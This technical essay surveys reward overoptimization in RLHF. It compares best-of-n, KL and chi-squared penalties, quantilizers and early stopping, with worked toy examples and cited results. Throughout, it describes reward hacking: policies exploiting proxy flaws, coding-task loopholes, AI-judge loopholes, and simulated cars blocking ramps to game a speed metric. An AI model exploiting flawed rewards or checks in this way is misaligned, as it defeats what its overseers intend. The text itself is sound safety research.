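This version suits a team that wants to know what to expect from its own recipe. The team has to measure the loss in each run before averaging. If the true reward peaks at step 100 in some runs and step 200 in others, averaging the curves first would flatten both peaks and make the loss look smaller. Even the correct average can hide a rare, large loss. If the true reward falls from 1 to −10 in one run out of twenty and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is only 0.55, so a high percentile of the loss is worth reporting too.

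Proxy-maximizing regret can't exceed worst-in-budget regret at the same k, because it covers a subset of the same policies. Algorithm-specific regret can't exceed worst-in-budget regret either, as long as every run stays within the budget. But it can be higher or lower than proxy-maximizing regret, because real optimizers don't follow the ideal path of maximizing the proxy at each budget.

### Best-of-n can't multiply by more than n

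For best-of-n there is no need to average over seeds, because its answer probabilities have an exact formula. Let F be the probability that a single reference sample scores no higher than answer y, and let F⁻ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns y when all n samples score no higher than y and at least one of them is y. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this has probability

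Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

The expression factors into F − F⁻, which equals π₀(y), and a sum of n terms, each at most 1. Best-of-n therefore returns y at most n times as often as the reference policy does. The same limit holds for any procedure that picks one of n reference samples, because the chance that y is among the samples is at most n · π₀(y).

The usual KL formula comes from a short calculation. Let u be the share of reference samples that score below a given answer. If every answer is individually very improbable, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy and has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ under best-of-n. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under best-of-n. Since log u averages −1/n there, the result is

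log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which many papers had treated as the exact KL divergence, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives two answers with equal probability and one scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n approaches always returning the better answer, and the KL divergence approaches log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit. They also show that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, as it often is for long answers. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the bound to infinitely many answers and, under a further condition, to tied scores.

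### KL-penalized optimization has no such limit

Researchers call the exact maximizer of the KL-penalized RLHF objective, Ĵ(π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀), the tilted policy:

π_τ(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r̂(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing out the KL terms, as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does, turns the objective into

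τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π_τ)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when π = π_τ. So the tilted policy is the unique maximizer. A similar identity in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that tilting with the proxy instead of the true reward lowers the penalized reward by τ times the KL divergence of the proxy's tilted policy from the true reward's.

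Mroueh notes that a fixed KL budget leads to the same kind of policy, with τ set so that the policy uses the whole budget. The worst policy within the budget also has this form, with −r in place of r̂. In small examples, two of the three regrets therefore reduce to finding the right τ.

The multiplier on each answer, e^(r̂(y)/τ)/Z, grows exponentially with the proxy reward, and its only limit is that probabilities can't exceed 1. With the A/B/C proxy that scores C at 5, lowering τ from 1.4 to 0.66 raises C's multiplier from 32 to about 1,300. Best-of-n would need at least 1,300 samples to produce C that often.

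Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with chances proportional to e^(r̂/τ). It becomes ordinary best-of-n as τ goes to zero and the tilted policy as n goes to infinity (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*). At any finite n, it still can't multiply an answer's probability by more than n.

Mroueh also proves that best-of-n and the tilted policy are close when the budget is large enough relative to the range of the rewards. The result doesn't justify swapping one for the other at modest budgets. For the A/B/C proxy and a budget of 1 nat, the bound allows a gap of thousands of nats, which is too loose to show that the two policies are close.

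### One nat, several outcomes

In the A/B/C example, the reference policy gives the dangerous answer C once in 10,000 responses, and the proxy scores it 5 although its true reward is −10. The table shows how different policies behave at about 1 nat of KL divergence, and includes best-of-16 for comparison.

| Policy | KL, nats | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
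| Highest true reward in the budget | 1.00 | 31% | 69% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Best-of-11 | 0.99 | 31% | 69% | 0.11% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.42 | 19% | 81% | 0.16% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Highest proxy reward in the budget | 1.00 | 58% | 29% | 13% | 0.95 | −1.02 |
| Lowest true reward in the budget | 1.00 | 80% | 4% | 15% | 0.81 | −1.49 |

Best-of-11 does almost as well as the best possible policy within 1 nat of the reference policy. The proxy-maximizing policy is the same distance from the reference policy and gives the dangerous answer about one time in eight. Best-of-16 is far safer than the proxy-maximizing policy, even though it is further from the reference policy.

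At a budget of 1 nat, worst-in-budget regret is 2.18, the gap between the best and worst policies in the table. This pair counts because the worst policy has the higher proxy reward. Proxy-maximizing regret is 1.17, because the true reward of the tilted policies peaks at 0.15 and then falls to −1.02. For best-of-n up to n = 11, regret is zero.

KL divergence allows this because it takes the logarithm of each probability ratio. Making C 1,300 times as likely contributes only 7.2 nats per unit of C's final probability, so at 13% it contributes 0.94 nats, nearly the whole budget. Best-of-11 can't concentrate its budget this way and uses almost all of it on B.

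The coverage coefficient, which doesn't use a logarithm, easily separates the two policies. It is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over answers sampled from π, which equals the sum of π(y)²/π₀(y). It is 4.8 for best-of-11 and 173 for the proxy-maximizing policy. The coefficient for best-of-n cannot exceed n, because none of its ratios exceeds n.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, and they conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. They point out that a policy can drift in ways that increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL. The A/B/C proxy is an extreme case of such a well-aimed change. A KL budget still makes sense for comparing runs of a single method, but the fact that a budget was safe for best-of-n is not evidence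 that it is safe for RLHF.

### Policy gradients take a path

The tilted policy is where KL-penalized training would end up if it ran to completion. Policy-gradient training moves toward it in small steps and may never reach it, and the policies along the way can be very different from it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example where a model starts with probability 1/6 on the best answer and 1/3 on the second-best, with the rest spread over worthless ones. Exact gradient steps at first widen the second-best answer's lead over the best one, because the second-best starts out more common.

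With the A/B/C proxy, this head start helps the designers. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, training uses exact gradients with a step size of 0.1, and there is no KL penalty. B's probability passes 90% after about 130 steps. The true reward later rises above 0.999 because C is still extremely rare. C takes over only after several hundred thousand steps. When this run is 1 nat from the reference policy, its true reward is 0.69, compared with −1.02 for the proxy-maximizing policy at the same distance.

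That delay is unreliable in a real run. A language model doesn't store a separate score for each answer, so an update that favours one answer also changes the probabilities of similar ones, on this prompt and others. Real training also has to estimate the gradient from samples. According to *MInTRL* (2026), training with a limited number of samples behaves as though the reward were cut off outside the set of answers that turn up. With 256 samples per step, C would turn up about once every 40 steps at its starting rate, so when it first appears and how strongly the run reacts depend partly on chance.

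The algorithm-specific version averages over seeds because runs of the same recipe can turn out differently. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and noted the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited one. A model that cheated more often before training did not always reach that point sooner. For the same starting model, the step varied considerably with the order of the prompts, the number of samples per prompt, the learning rate and chance. When the researchers used five runs of a recipe to predict the median step in five other runs of the same recipe, the average error was about 24%.

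Policy gradients can also reach behaviour that no realistic number of reference samples would reveal. Best-of-n always draws from the reference policy, but as Gao and colleagues observe, each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced. An exploit might require ten unusual choices in a row, each with probability 0.1 under the reference policy. The reference policy would complete it once in ten billion attempts, and best-of-10,000 at most once in a million. But if the proxy gives a little extra reward for each choice, training can make the choices common one by one. Once each has a probability of 0.9, the policy completes the exploit 35% of the time.

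Without those intermediate rewards, training has nothing to build on. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in large action spaces, sampling practically never reaches paths outside the set of choices in which the reference model has high confidence. That seems right for an exploit that is rewarded only when complete, but it doesn't rule out one that is rewarded step by step. Evaluators can check what happened in a given run by sampling the model equally often before and after training. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) does this for correct solutions, and sorts problems by whether the original model, the trained model, both or neither solved them. The same comparison would work for exploits, although finding none in 256 samples from the original model can't show that an exploit was out of reach from the start.

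In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied models trained against AI judges. Samples from the starting policy, combined with a test of what the judge accepts, predicted well which flaw a run would exploit first. The same method did not predict which flaws would take over later, once training had changed the policy.

### Where the path turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation of why true reward often rises and then falls. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper plots each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. In this space, each reward function has a single direction of steepest increase. The possible points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a policy that never acts at random.

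An optimizer that follows steepest ascent starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a face, it turns and follows the part of the proxy's direction that lies along the face. The new direction may point away from the true reward, and every later turn brings the same risk. The proxy also gains less per unit of distance after each turn, so the path moves further from the proxy's original direction.

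A single prompt with three answers is enough to show this, because the polytope is then a triangle. Suppose a useless answer has true and proxy rewards of 0, a concise answer has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.9, and a padded answer has a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. The angle between the two rewards is about 29 degrees. Starting from equal probabilities, steepest ascent moves probability from the useless answer to the other two until the useless answer has none left, which raises the true reward from 0.53 to 0.79. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to move probability from the concise answer to the padded one, which lowers the true reward to 0.60.

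Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for stopping early. The designers need an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, but they don't need to know the true reward itself. Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. A true reward up to θ away from the proxy could be at an angle of φ + θ to the step, and the step would lower it if that sum exceeded 90 degrees. This is possible exactly when cos φ < sin θ, so training should stop as soon as

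(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ · ‖r̂‖

Here ‖r̂‖ is the length of the proxy reward after removing the parts that don't affect how policies rank. In the example, the ratio of the left side to ‖r̂‖ is 1 on the first stretch and 0.09 after the turn. A designer who is sure only that the angle is below 30 degrees has a threshold of 0.5 and stops at the turn, where the true reward is highest on the path.

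The rule protects against every true reward within θ of the proxy, so it often stops too soon for the actual one. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping at the turn would have given up about 5% of the available reward. The researchers measured this loss on grid worlds, a cliff-walking task, random MDPs and tree-shaped MDPs, using pairs of random rewards and blends of the two. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule, and in none with it. However, the rule's average loss of true reward ranged from 10% in the random MDPs to 44% in the cliff task. The median loss in the random MDPs was close to zero, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the loss there.

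Those are large losses to accept for preventing a fall in true reward that happened in about a fifth of cases, though the loss was smaller when θ was small. The authors recommend the method when avoiding such a fall is essential. They also derive a training objective that finds the policy with the best worst-case true reward among all policies, not just those along a single path, by penalizing visit counts at right angles to the proxy's direction. Both methods need a trustworthy θ. If the real angle is larger than the bound, the stopping rule may offer no protection.

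Applying the geometry to language models raises a deeper difficulty. Karwowski and colleagues expect most optimizers to roughly follow steepest ascent, and their experiments start from a policy that acts uniformly at random. A language model starts from a very uneven policy, and common training methods move probabilities in proportion to their current size. With the original A/B/C proxy, which is 164 degrees from the true reward, steepest ascent in visit counts raises C's probability and lowers the true reward from the first step. Best-of-n and the exact policy gradient both raise the true reward at first. An accurate angle bound would rule out any optimization of this proxy, even best-of-43.

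### Quantilizers limit reach by design

Designers can choose an optimizer with limited reach instead of working out which policies an optimizer will reach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal for one, the quantilizer, in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. With that base distribution and q = 0.1, it imitates the best-scoring tenth of human behaviour. At q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a pure maximizer.

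As Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. So if each action does some hidden amount of harm that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit can guarantee a better result, provided the proxy's underestimates are bounded. Unlike a KL budget, this limit applies to every action separately, so the optimizer can't make one terrible answer far more likely by staying close to the base distribution elsewhere.

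With the reference policy as the base distribution, a quantilizer handles the A/B/C proxy well.

| q | Largest multiplier | Chance of C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10% | 1.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100% | 5.00 | −10 |

The proxy overrates C by 15 points, so it overrates the reference policy by 0.0015 on average. The guarantee is that a quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus 0.0015/q. At q = 0.1 this lower bound is 0.989, which is exactly the policy's true reward. This quantilizer also beats best-of-n at every n, because it can discard all the A answers without a large multiplier on C.

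It does so well because sound answers make up a tenth of what the reference policy already produces. If B were as rare as C, q = 0.1 would produce B only 0.1% of the time, and any q small enough to make B common would make C common too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises this kind of objection to limited optimization in general. It argues that limiting optimization restricts useful planning along with harmful planning, reduces performance significantly, and probably isn't worth that loss. This worry is reasonable for systems meant to find solutions people wouldn't think of, but weaker where ordinary good answers are enough.

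The guarantee also assumes that the proxy errs only by overrating actions. Carey shows that it fails if the proxy can underrate some actions without limit, because large hidden benefits in ordinary behaviour can then mask large hidden costs in the top fraction. In that case, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If the hidden costs have a maximum but the hidden benefits don't, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

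Carey's experiments had mixed results. In versions of a hill-climbing car task, a hopping robot task and a pinball game, agents trained to maximize a flawed proxy scored well on it and badly on the true reward. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than those agents in all three. But only the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, while he trained approximate ones on limited samples of play.

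MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A limit of 1/q on each decision compounds, so after ten decisions at q = 0.1, a sequence can become ten billion times as likely, enough to make the ten-step exploit certain. Applying the limit to whole sequences avoids this, but the system must then rank complete plans and sample them from the base distribution.

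That distribution also has to be safe to begin with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with a single rotten one, which is safe even though nobody has inspected each apple. It then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the reference policy, but nobody has fully checked its rare behaviour. At q = 0.01, a harmful answer that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 times can appear as often as once in 100.

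## Bounding the loss from the error seen before optimization

The quantilizer's guarantee depends only on the average harm under the base distribution and the limit of 1/q on how much more likely any action can become. Similar reasoning works for other optimizers. If designers know the proxy's error on the reference policy's answers and how strongly the optimizer can concentrate on particular answers, they can bound the error on the optimized policy's answers. Mathematicians call this a change of measure.

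### Carrying the error over

Write Δ(y) for |r̂(y) − r(y)|, the size of the proxy's error on answer y. A policy's true reward falls short of its proxy reward by at most its average error:

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − E[Δ], with y drawn from π

For best-of-n, no answer becomes more than n times as likely, so the average of Δ² can grow at most n-fold from its starting value, the reference error ε². An average is never larger than the square root of the average square. Under best-of-n, therefore,

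E[Δ] ≤ √(n · ε²)

The A/B/C proxy has a reference error of 0.0225, so the bound at n = 43 is 0.98. The actual average error is only 0.064, because C turns up 0.43% of the time and the proxy's error on it is 15. The bound guarantees only that the true reward is at least 0.02, which is below its starting value of 0.10, so it doesn't show that optimization helped. The true reward actually rose to 0.94.

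The bound is so loose because squaring gives a rare, large error much more weight. The average absolute error under the reference policy is 0.0015. Best-of-n can multiply that by at most n, which gives a bound of 0.0645 at n = 43 that is almost exact. This simpler bound is tighter until n = 10,000, where both equal 15. However, the squared-error bound also works for optimizers with no fixed limit on how much they multiply an answer's probability.

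For a general policy, the trick is to multiply and divide by the reference probabilities and then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

E[Δ] = Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y)) · Δ(y) ≤ √(C(π) · ε²)

The coverage coefficient, C(π) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y), replaces n. Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence χ²(π ‖ π₀), which some authors define with an extra factor of 1/2.

| Policy | KL, nats | Coverage coefficient | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
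|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-11 | 0.99 | 4.8 | 0.33 | 0.016 |
| Best-of-43 | 2.2 | 9.9 | 0.47 | 0.064 |
| Highest proxy reward within 1 nat | 1.00 | 173 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is exact when a policy multiplies each answer's probability in proportion to the proxy's error on that answer. The proxy-maximizing policy comes close to this, making C about 1,300 times as likely and B only three times as likely. Best-of-n mostly raises the probability of B, which the proxy scores correctly. The bound is therefore nearly exact for the dangerous policy but greatly overestimates the loss from the safe ones.

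A KL budget needs a different inequality. The tilted policy maximizes expected reward minus τ times KL, and the maximum is τ log Z. Putting the error Δ in place of the reward gives, for every τ > 0,

E[Δ] ≤ τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ · log E₀[e^(Δ/τ)]

where E₀ is the average under the reference policy. This is the entropy inequality, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For the A/B/C proxy at 1 nat, the best choice is τ ≈ 2, which limits the average error to 2.33. The limit is the same for every policy at that distance, so it can't separate best-of-11 from the proxy-maximizing policy.

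The last term is an exponential moment of the error, and it depends heavily on rare answers. If the error has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, choosing the best τ limits the rise in average error to σ√(2 · KL). Assuming this for the A/B/C proxy, with σ = 0.15, gives an average error of at most about 0.21 at 1 nat, but the proxy-maximizing policy's error is more than nine times that.

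Aminian and colleagues measure error with (1/b) · log E₀[e^(bΔ²)], where a larger b puts more weight on large errors. The measure approaches the mean squared error as b goes to 0 and the largest squared error as b grows. For the A/B/C proxy, it rises from 0.085 at b = 0.01 to 43 at b = 0.05 and approaches 225 as b grows further, entirely because of one answer in 10,000.

### What reference error can promise

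These bounds compare a policy's proxy reward with its true reward. Huang and colleagues ask how much true reward a method must lose relative to a good comparison policy π*. The method can sample from the reference policy and use each sample's probability and proxy reward, but it has no access to the true reward.

They prove that no such method can promise a regret below

¼ · √(C · ε²)

where C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. More precisely, for every method and every C from 16 up to the largest value the reference policy allows, there is some true reward, proxy and comparison policy within those limits on which the method loses at least this much. Extra computation doesn't help, because the proxy scores alone don't reveal which rare, high-scoring answers deserve their scores.

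The result describes the worst case for a given ε² and C, and many proxies lead to much less regret. In the A/B/C example, a policy that always answers B has C = 10, so √(C · ε²) is 0.47, but best-of-43 has a regret of only 0.06.

For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and R, they bound the regret by a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n · ε²)

The first term is the price of drawing too few answers. If the comparison policy favours answers that are about C times rarer under the reference policy, a batch needs roughly C draws to contain one. The second term is the error bound derived above. Since one term falls with n and the other rises, there is a best n, proportional to

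(R · C · log(R/ε) / ε)^(2/3)

At that n, the regret bound is proportional to (R · C · ε² · log(R/ε))^(1/3). Ignoring the logarithm, cutting the reward model's root-mean-square error ε to a hundredth lowers the best-of-n bound by a factor of 22, but the general limit by a factor of 100. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-n improves at the slower rate, so the gap isn't just a weakness of their proof.

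Best-of-n does much better if the comparison policy never makes any answer much more likely than the reference policy does. Let C∞ be the largest ratio π*(y)/π₀(y). The first term then shrinks exponentially, as e^(−n/C∞), and with a well-chosen n the regret falls to about √(C∞ · ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. For the policy that always answers B, both coefficients are 10, and 43 draws miss B only about 1% of the time. C∞ can be far larger than C, because C is an average and C∞ depends only on the most extreme answer.

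### A penalty that matches the error

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound also suggests a better optimizer. It guarantees a true reward of at least Ĵ(π) − √(C(π) · ε²), so a cautious designer could maximize that. For any β > 0, the square root is at most half of βC(π) + ε²/β, and only the first part depends on the policy. This leaves the objective

Ĵ(π) − (β/2) · C(π)

which is proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty. Its maximizer is

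π_β(y) = π₀(y) · max(r̂(y) − λ, 0)/β

with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier on an answer grows in a straight line with its proxy reward, whereas a KL penalty lets it grow exponentially.

The regret bound takes three steps. The true reward of π_β is at least its penalized proxy reward minus ε²/(2β). By definition, its penalized proxy reward is at least as high as the comparison policy's. And the comparison policy's proxy reward is below its true reward by at most √(C · ε²). Adding these up,

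regret ≤ √(C · ε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

Choosing β = √(ε²/C) makes the total 2√(C · ε²), which is within a factor of eight of the lower bound for any method.

On the A/B/C proxy, that choice is β = 0.047. The resulting policy answers B 99.1% of the time and C 0.9%, for a true reward of 0.90. The best possible β, about 0.10, gives 0.945, slightly above best-of-43. With a KL penalty, the best possible τ gives 0.15. The proxy and the reference policy are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty. The chi-squared penalty still fails if β is very small. At β = 0.001, the policy answers C 40% of the time.

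Huang and colleagues turn this into a sampling method called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws n answers to estimate λ, then goes through a second batch, accepts each answer with probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one accepted. Drawing more answers only brings the output distribution closer to π_β, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. Up to a logarithmic factor, about R/β samples are enough, whereas approximating the KL-penalized policy in this way can take a number of samples exponential in R/β.

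They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school maths problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. They generated about 20,000 responses to each problem and drew repeated subsamples from them. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the chi-squared method's accuracy kept rising. The table gives the change in accuracy from the starting model, Phi-3-Mini, with margins of about plus or minus one point.

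| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method, best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The penalty makes little difference except with the weakest reward model. The comparison favours the chi-squared method, because the researchers tuned β but left n fixed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues expected a small gap here because, when answers are simply right or wrong, C and C∞ are equal for the best policy, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already near the limit. Tests that grade the quality of a whole proof might separate the methods further.

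### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no KL

The entropy inequality gives no bound if the exponential moment is infinite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL budget then gives no protection. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0. A tail of 1/x³ is heavy, while normal and exponential tails are light.

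Their construction picks a high threshold t and looks at all the answers that score above it. The new policy raises their combined probability to c/t, without changing their proportions relative to each other, and scales every other answer down slightly. Since these answers all score more than t, they add at least c to the average proxy reward. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log((c/t)/P(score > t))

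With a heavy tail, log(1/P(score > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the true reward is always between 0 and 1, but under the reference policy the proxy exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for all x > 1. The average proxy reward starts at 1.5. With c = 10, the new policy raises this average above 16 at every threshold in the table. The last column gives the divergence from the reference policy for the same change if the proxy instead has an exponential tail, e^(−x).

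| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | KL, tail 1/x³ | Coverage coefficient, tail 1/x³ | KL, tail e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 | 10.0 |

At a threshold of 10,000, the policy has changed only one answer in a thousand, so its true reward can't have risen by more than 0.001, yet its proxy reward has risen by 15. If the share of changed answers shrinks a little more slowly than 1/t, the proxy gain grows without limit as the threshold t rises. With a share of 1/t^0.8 and a threshold of 10¹⁰, the average proxy reward is about 150, while the KL divergence is less than a millionth of a nat.

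With the exponential tail, the required KL settles near 10 nats. At a KL of 0.02 nats, no policy could raise that proxy's average from 1 to more than about 1.2. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, under a light-tailed distribution, a limited KL allows only a limited gain, which vanishes as KL goes to zero.

As the threshold rises, KL falls but the coverage coefficient grows in proportion to the threshold, so a hundredfold rise in one is a hundredfold rise in the other. The heavy-tailed proxy has a reference error of at most 3, so a policy with a coverage coefficient of 2 would have an average error of at most √6, or about 2.4. A chi-squared budget therefore limits the average error here, although it too would fail if the tail were heavy enough to make the mean squared error infinite.

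Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend this to a family of budgets based on Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. They prove that any such budget of order above 1 keeps the proxy gain finite for tails like e^(−√x), which are heavy by the definition above. The same argument applies to best-of-n, whose proxy gain grows no faster than a power of log n under those tails.

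Changing the penalty doesn't make a proxy with heavy-tailed error useful to optimize, though. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only the answers that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of those answers returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises, because the highest scores almost always come from extreme errors. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the proxy reward is enormous but the true reward is no better than without optimization.

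### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

A language model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible answers, so the reward error on them can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but it could still look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, and so were the Pythia model's scores on random strings of tokens. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings were ambiguous.

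Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would incur 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average proxy reward by less than 0.03. In the construction, by contrast, a policy gains enormous proxy reward with very little divergence. But the researchers couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and they measured the tail of the score, so they could only infer the tail of the error. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to inflate the rewards artificially or attack the reward model to test their penalties.

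Light tails alone don't guarantee safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. But Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are not independent, so that answers with very high errors tend to be bad. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward and is never heavy-tailed, but harder selection still stops improving the true reward.

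The A/B/C proxy fits that explanation. Its largest error is 15, so its tails are as light as possible, but that error falls on the worst answer. Heavy tails would be reason enough to distrust a KL budget, but the evidence so far suggests that such budgets usually fail for other reasons.

It is also unclear whether training would find the policies in the construction, because the theorem proves only that they exist. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed KL penalty coefficient, proxy reward and KL would more likely both grow large. They worry more about the common practice of holding KL near a fixed target during training. Making a rare exploit more extreme then adds almost no KL, so there is little incentive to use the allowed KL on better answers.

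*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy moves without repairing the proxy. That seems fair, and it applies to chi-squared penalties too. Chi-squared penalties are better hedges because they penalize making a rare answer common much more heavily than KL does.

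### Correlation in place of squared error

Unlike squared error, the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues require of a proxy doesn't depend on the proxy's scale. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars try to reduce everyone's travel time. Average speed is a natural proxy, because in ordinary driving faster traffic means shorter journeys. But cars trained to maximize it block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving quickly while the drivers on the ramps never get onto the highway.

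Let ρ be the correlation. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward in those units. The standardized proxy is then ρ times the standardized true reward, plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the remainder can contribute at most √χ² to the new policy's average, which gives

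gain in true reward ≥ (g − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))/ρ

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward that is consistent with the same correlation. Their bound is

gain in true reward ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

The A/B/C proxy has a correlation of 0.88. Converted back to ordinary units, the two bounds look like this:

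| Policy | Gain guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | Gain guaranteed by Liu, Sun and Zheng | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-43 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Highest proxy reward within 1 nat | −1.20 | −1.12 | −1.12 |

These are far more informative than the bound that uses n. A developer who knew the correlation and the two standard deviations exactly could approve the first policy and reject the second without seeing a sample from either. The second bound is this tight partly because there are only three answers, so the true reward can vary little once its correlation is fixed.

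Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five settings, including a simulated pandemic, a simulated insulin pump for diabetes patients, a small gridworld, and RLHF with a larger reward model as the true reward. Under their theory, tasks with many steps need a penalty on visit counts rather than on the probabilities of individual actions. For example, an insulin pump policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but over time it takes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

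The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, using the best penalty strength in each case. Higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.7 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
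| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

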